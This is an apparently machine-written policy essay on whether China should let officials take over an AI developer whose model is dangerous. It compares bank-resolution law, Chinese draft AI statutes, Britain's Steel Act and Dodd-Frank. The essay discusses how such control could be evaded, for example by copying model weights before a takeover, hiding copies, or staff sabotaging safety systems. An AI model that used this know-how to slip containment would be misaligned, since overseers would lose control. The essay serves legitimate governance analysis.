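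Su's argument that a takeover amounts to expropriation in practice is stronger for an AI developer than for a bank. Regulators take over a bank to preserve its remaining value. Officials who took over a profitable developer to switch off its best product would destroy value for the public's benefit, and the shareholders would bear the loss.

The most sensible reading is that the state requisitions property when it uses a company's chips or models for its own work, but not when it only manages the company. A drafter could avoid most of the dispute by providing compensation for both use and damage, but not for profits from a service the company had no right to offer.

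### What the legislature and scholars are planning

The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) records. The project is still at an early stage. The Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan lists AI among its preparatory items, which agencies research and draft for the committee to take up if circumstances allow.

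The State Council's own plan is more ambitious. It calls for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, according to a translation published by the National Law Review. In March, Justice Minister He Rong had spoken only of faster research on legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Caixin reports that in November the NDRC, China's planning agency, added that safety standards should cover the whole life of an AI system. None of these statements mentions taking over a developer.

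The legislature is dealing with AI in other bills. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At the session that ended on 6 November, lawmakers ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua lists no AI statute among the laws they passed.

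*AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026) excerpts a Legal Daily interview with Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University. In the excerpts, they favour rules for particular sectors first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. Their priorities for the next three to five years include data, liability and moving the rules on algorithm filing into higher-ranking legislation, but not a takeover power. Moving the filing rules would remove the doubt about whether a ministry rule can authorise the suspension of a service.

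Academics have written several drafts of an AI law of their own. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) translates one from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The draft proposes a national AI office and a "negative list" of risky AI that companies could not develop or offer without a permit. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a 2024 draft by Zhang, Yang and other scholars, sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) lists its other main subjects as supervision, "critical AI" and penalties.

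Zhejiang University published the newest draft AI law, which has 99 articles, on 24 September 2026. According to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), the draft grades an AI system by its power to act, its reliability and the importance of its task, and regulates the match between them. The word *jieguan* appears in that news report, but there it means a person taking over control from an AI system.

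Published summaries of these drafts describe permits, assessments, liability and penalties. None mentions officials running a developer, though a summary could leave out a minor clause. The Zhejiang University draft seems the least likely to lead to a takeover power. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's digital law institute, told Red Star that risk comes from a mismatch between system and task, and that a weak system should move to easier work. *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay setting out the same theory, criticises calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many prior approvals.

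### What a drafter could take from the banking rules

| Element | What would transfer | What the drafter would have to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Special duties for a defined class of firms | A definition of that class |
| Trigger | Intervention before the harm occurs | Tests and thresholds for dangerous models |
| Authority | A published decision by one regulator | A regulator able to judge models |
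| Staff | A duty on existing staff to cooperate | A source of independent engineers |
| Time limit | A fixed maximum | A much shorter period |
| Funding | Contributions from the industry | The fund itself |
| Exit | Return to the owners, sale or closure | A test of when the danger has passed |
| Court review | Review after the event | A procedure for secret technical evidence |

#### Licence and trigger

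A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, so licensing identifies the firms that the takeover power covers. An AI developer needs only an ordinary business licence and, for many public services, a filing. A takeover statute would also have to cover developers that use powerful models internally. The negative list in the 2023 model law would be one way to identify them.

Another option is to use a computing threshold to define which developers are covered. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Such a threshold is fairly easy to check, but it misses a developer that reaches the same ability with less computing, for example by training on another model's answers. A Lawfare essay on self-regulation calls the definition of a "frontier developer" a perennial problem. A threshold combined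 with a power to add named companies would probably work best, as long as a company could challenge its listing.

The trigger for a takeover is harder to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reviews a regulatory framework that OpenAI proposed for the United States and finds that most of the necessary measurement methods, thresholds and assessors do not yet exist. Sun finds a similar problem in the Zhejiang draft, which still lacks details such as how to test a system's reliability and how large a mismatch has to be.

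Banking law is less precise than this contrast suggests, because "credit crisis" has no number attached to it either. An AI statute could also rely partly on the company's conduct, which is easier to prove than danger. For example, it could require the regulator to show that:

- independent testers had found that a model could cause mass casualties or disable essential services
- the company had missed a deadline to remove the danger
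- suspending the public service would not be enough

Developer B clearly meets the second condition, and meets the third if it keeps using the model internally. Only the first condition requires technical judgment. The main drawback is that a company afraid of a takeover has less reason to look for dangerous abilities, much as a weak bank has reason to hide its bad loans. The statute would therefore need to require testing, and should also treat concealment as a ground for intervention.

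#### Authority and staff

Banks have one main regulator, while AI developers answer to several, including the internet regulator (the CAC), the NDRC and the police. The CAC already handles filings, which is a reason to give it the takeover power, but much of its work concerns online content and it has no experience of running companies. A new AI office could build the expertise, though it would take years. Until then, the CAC could decide on takeovers with the written agreement of a second agency, which would also help prevent hasty decisions.

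Taking over an AI developer would create a conflict of interest that hardly exists in banking. A state that took over Developer B would hold a model able to attack power grids, and its military or security services might want to keep it, whereas a bank regulator has no use for a failed bank's loans. The statute would need to forbid any use of the model beyond making it safe, and to require a record of everyone who had access. Without these rules, developers would have good reason to suspect that the stated danger was a pretext.

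Finding people to run the company would be difficult too. At Baoshang, China Construction Bank supplied staff who knew how to run a bank. The engineers best able to run Developer B work for its competitors, and would learn its trade secrets while running it. University and state laboratories are a safer source, but have fewer people who have worked on the largest models.

The takeover group would therefore depend on Developer B's own staff. The statute could copy the banking rule that directors, managers and other staff must perform their duties as the regulator directs. But under the Labour Contract Law, employees can normally resign with 30 days' notice. Retention pay would do more to keep engineers than legal threats, so the statute should expressly allow the takeover group to offer it.

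#### Time limit and funding

A two-year takeover is too long for a company whose products may be out of date within a year. If Developer B could release nothing for two years, it might have no business left to return. A first term of 90 days, with one extension subject to court approval, would give engineers time to secure a model and perhaps retrain it. A regulator that needed longer could use ordinary supervision or apply to close the company.

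The company would quickly run short of money if the takeover removed its main source of income. Suppose Developer B spends 200 million yuan a month on staff and computing, and earns 250 million. If switching off the model cuts its income to 50 million, the shortfall is 150 million a month, or 900 million over six months. The company could cover this from its reserves at first. After that, the money would have to come from the state budget or from a fund that developers pay into, which China does not have. Charging the company afterwards would be fair if it had defied a lawful order, but not if the testers had been wrong.

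#### Exit and court review

A bank recovers when it has enough capital and cash, whereas a developer would recover when the danger was gone, perhaps because independent tests showed the model to be safe or the company had deleted it. The danger could return, because managers who had refused to cooperate could train a similar model as soon as they were back in charge. The regulator would therefore need power to bar them from senior posts or to attach conditions to the company's future work. A forced sale would go further and should require full compensation.

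The case for prompt court review is stronger for AI developers than for banks. Once officials have secured a model, there is no equivalent of a bank run, so a judge can take a week or two to hear both sides. The owners of a solvent company also have more to lose than those of a failing bank. The evidence might describe how to carry out an attack, so the court would need closed hearings and its own technical experts. Making the takeover decision final, as the Foreign Investment Law does for security reviews, would be a mistake because nobody outside the agencies could then check whether the danger was real.

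### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

#### The company may be profitable

Regulators normally take over a bank because it is failing, when its shareholders have little left to lose and its managers have shown that they cannot keep it going. A dangerous AI developer may be growing fast and very well run as a business. Critics could fairly object that China would be applying a measure meant for insolvency to a financially healthy company.

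The existing powers do not require insolvency, however. The regulator can take over an insurer whose unlawful conduct endangers its solvency, and a city can take over a water plant in an emergency even if the operator has done nothing wrong. In both cases, other people would suffer if the managers stayed in charge.

A company can also look profitable because it does not carry the full cost of its risks. It cannot pay for a disaster larger than its assets, which Lawfare calls the judgment-proof problem in proposing a liability scheme for AI companies. If Developer B is worth 50 billion yuan and its model could cause 500 billion in damage, its owners can lose at most a tenth of that. A bank's shareholders are in a similar position once most of the possible losses would fall on depositors. This is a good argument for some special power over developers, but not by itself for having officials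 run the whole company.

#### Models can be copied

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, so if an engineer copies them an hour before a takeover begins, taking control of the company does not contain the danger. A bank's loan book is different, because a stolen copy does not entitle the thief to any repayments.

The government would reduce this risk by keeping the takeover secret until the announcement and taking control of the servers immediately. Running the largest models also takes expensive chips, which limits what a fleeing employee could do alone, though another company or a foreign government would have the chips. A takeover can't recall weights that a developer has already published, as many Chinese companies do. The power would therefore matter most after a developer trains a model and before it releases it.

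#### The parent may be abroad

A Chinese takeover decision would bind a developer's company in Beijing, but it would not clearly bind a parent company in the Cayman Islands or a subsidiary in Singapore that owned the rights to the model.

The Draft Financial Law would let authorities require a failing firm to bring assets back from abroad, and an AI statute could copy that power. It would be more reliable to require each covered developer, in advance, to keep its most powerful models, the rights to them and the people who maintain them in one mainland company. That would make a takeover workable, but it would also make it harder for developers to raise foreign money and serve foreign customers, and some might leave China before the rule took effect.

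### Two foreign statutes

Britain's Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 deals with a company that may be solvent but wants to stop doing something the public needs. Parliament passed it in one day, 12 April 2025, to stop the Chinese owner of British Steel from closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. A minister can direct a steel company to keep using specified assets. If the company does not comply, the minister can enter the site and do what the company could have done with those assets. Disobeying a direction is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act does not itself transfer ownership, and it leaves the details of compensation to regulations.

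A Chinese drafter could borrow the Act's order of steps, in which officials take control only after the company has failed to follow a direction. Limiting the power to named assets is also useful, because officials could control one data centre or model and leave the rest of the company alone. A drafter should not copy the Act's lack of an expiry date. The Act was also designed to keep equipment running, which is simpler than making a dangerous model safe.

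The American orderly liquidation authority, in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, covers large financial companies whose failure would threaten the financial system. Normally the boards of the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer, the FDIC, must each recommend its use by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury secretary then decides after consulting the president. If the company's board objects, a federal court in Washington has 24 hours to review in secret whether the company is a financial company and is in default or in danger of default. The FDIC takes over if the court finds the decision reasonable or does not rule in time.

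The 24-hour review shows that a court can examine a takeover in advance without much delay, although few judges could evaluate an AI model in a day. Requiring several agencies to agree would suit China, where responsibility for AI is already divided. The statute also protects directors from liability to shareholders if they consent to the takeover in good faith, and a similar rule could persuade the board of a Cayman parent to cooperate. The takeover can last three years, with up to two more, which is far too long for an AI company. It must also end in liquidation, which would be a waste if only one of a developer's models was dangerous.

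### Proposals for AI companies

The 2025 and 2026 proposals closest to bank resolution copy its funding or its supervision, but they leave out the receiver, the official who takes charge of a failed firm.

The liability scheme in Lawfare is modelled on the associations through which American insurers cover the claims of a failed member. Leading AI companies would be jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company could not pay for. If an accident caused $50 billion of damage and that company could pay $20 billion, the others would share the remaining $30 billion. A version on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests estimating each company's risk with a formula based on factors such as its computing power and AI revenue, much as the FDIC sets its charges. The companies would then have a reason to watch each other.

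The obvious objection to the scheme is that careful companies would pay for reckless ones, though supporters can reply that this gives companies a reason to watch each other. A more serious weakness is that watching a competitor doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. The scheme would be a good source of money for a Chinese fund, but it would need a regulator with authority to act on what the companies found.

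Other proposals would create an industry body under government supervision. Lawfare describes one whose rules would bind all frontier developers, and proposes guarding against industry capture through careful design of the body's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House chief of staff was reviewing a plan for AI oversight meant to satisfy both Wall Street and Silicon Valley. An industry body could supply the testers that a takeover trigger needs, but it would be a poor choice to run a member company because its other members would be that company's competitors.

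New Consensus warns that if AI investment proves to be a bubble, policymakers will probably bail out large companies and leave the public with the losses. Officials could use a takeover fund for such a bailout by describing a developer's financial trouble as a safety problem. The statute should therefore exclude financial distress as a ground for takeover and leave it to bankruptcy law.

### Would a narrower power be enough?

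Governments can stop a model without running the company that made it. In June 2026 the American government effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Claims Journal reports that export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and that OpenAI made significant changes before releasing GPT-5.6. Both companies called the measures excessive but complied, so the episode does not show what would happen if a developer refused.

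The best case for a power over the whole company comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which argues that regulation should cover a developer's activities as a whole. Some risks do not come from any one model. For example, a company may protect its research secrets poorly, or an employee may sabotage its safety systems. An order to switch off a model would solve neither problem. But the Carnegie paper is about regulation in general, and officials could deal with most such failures by ordering better security or removing a manager.

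China would do better to start with a power over specified models and data centres. It could apply to internal use as well as public services, which would close the largest gap in the current rules. If Developer B ignored an order, an appointed team could take control of the data centre, secure the weights and supervise the engineers for up to 90 days. The board would keep running the rest of the company, including the safe products whose revenue pays the staff.

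This would fail if the managers had hidden copies elsewhere or told their engineers not to help. Officials would then need authority over the company itself, and a statute could allow a full takeover at that point if a court approved.
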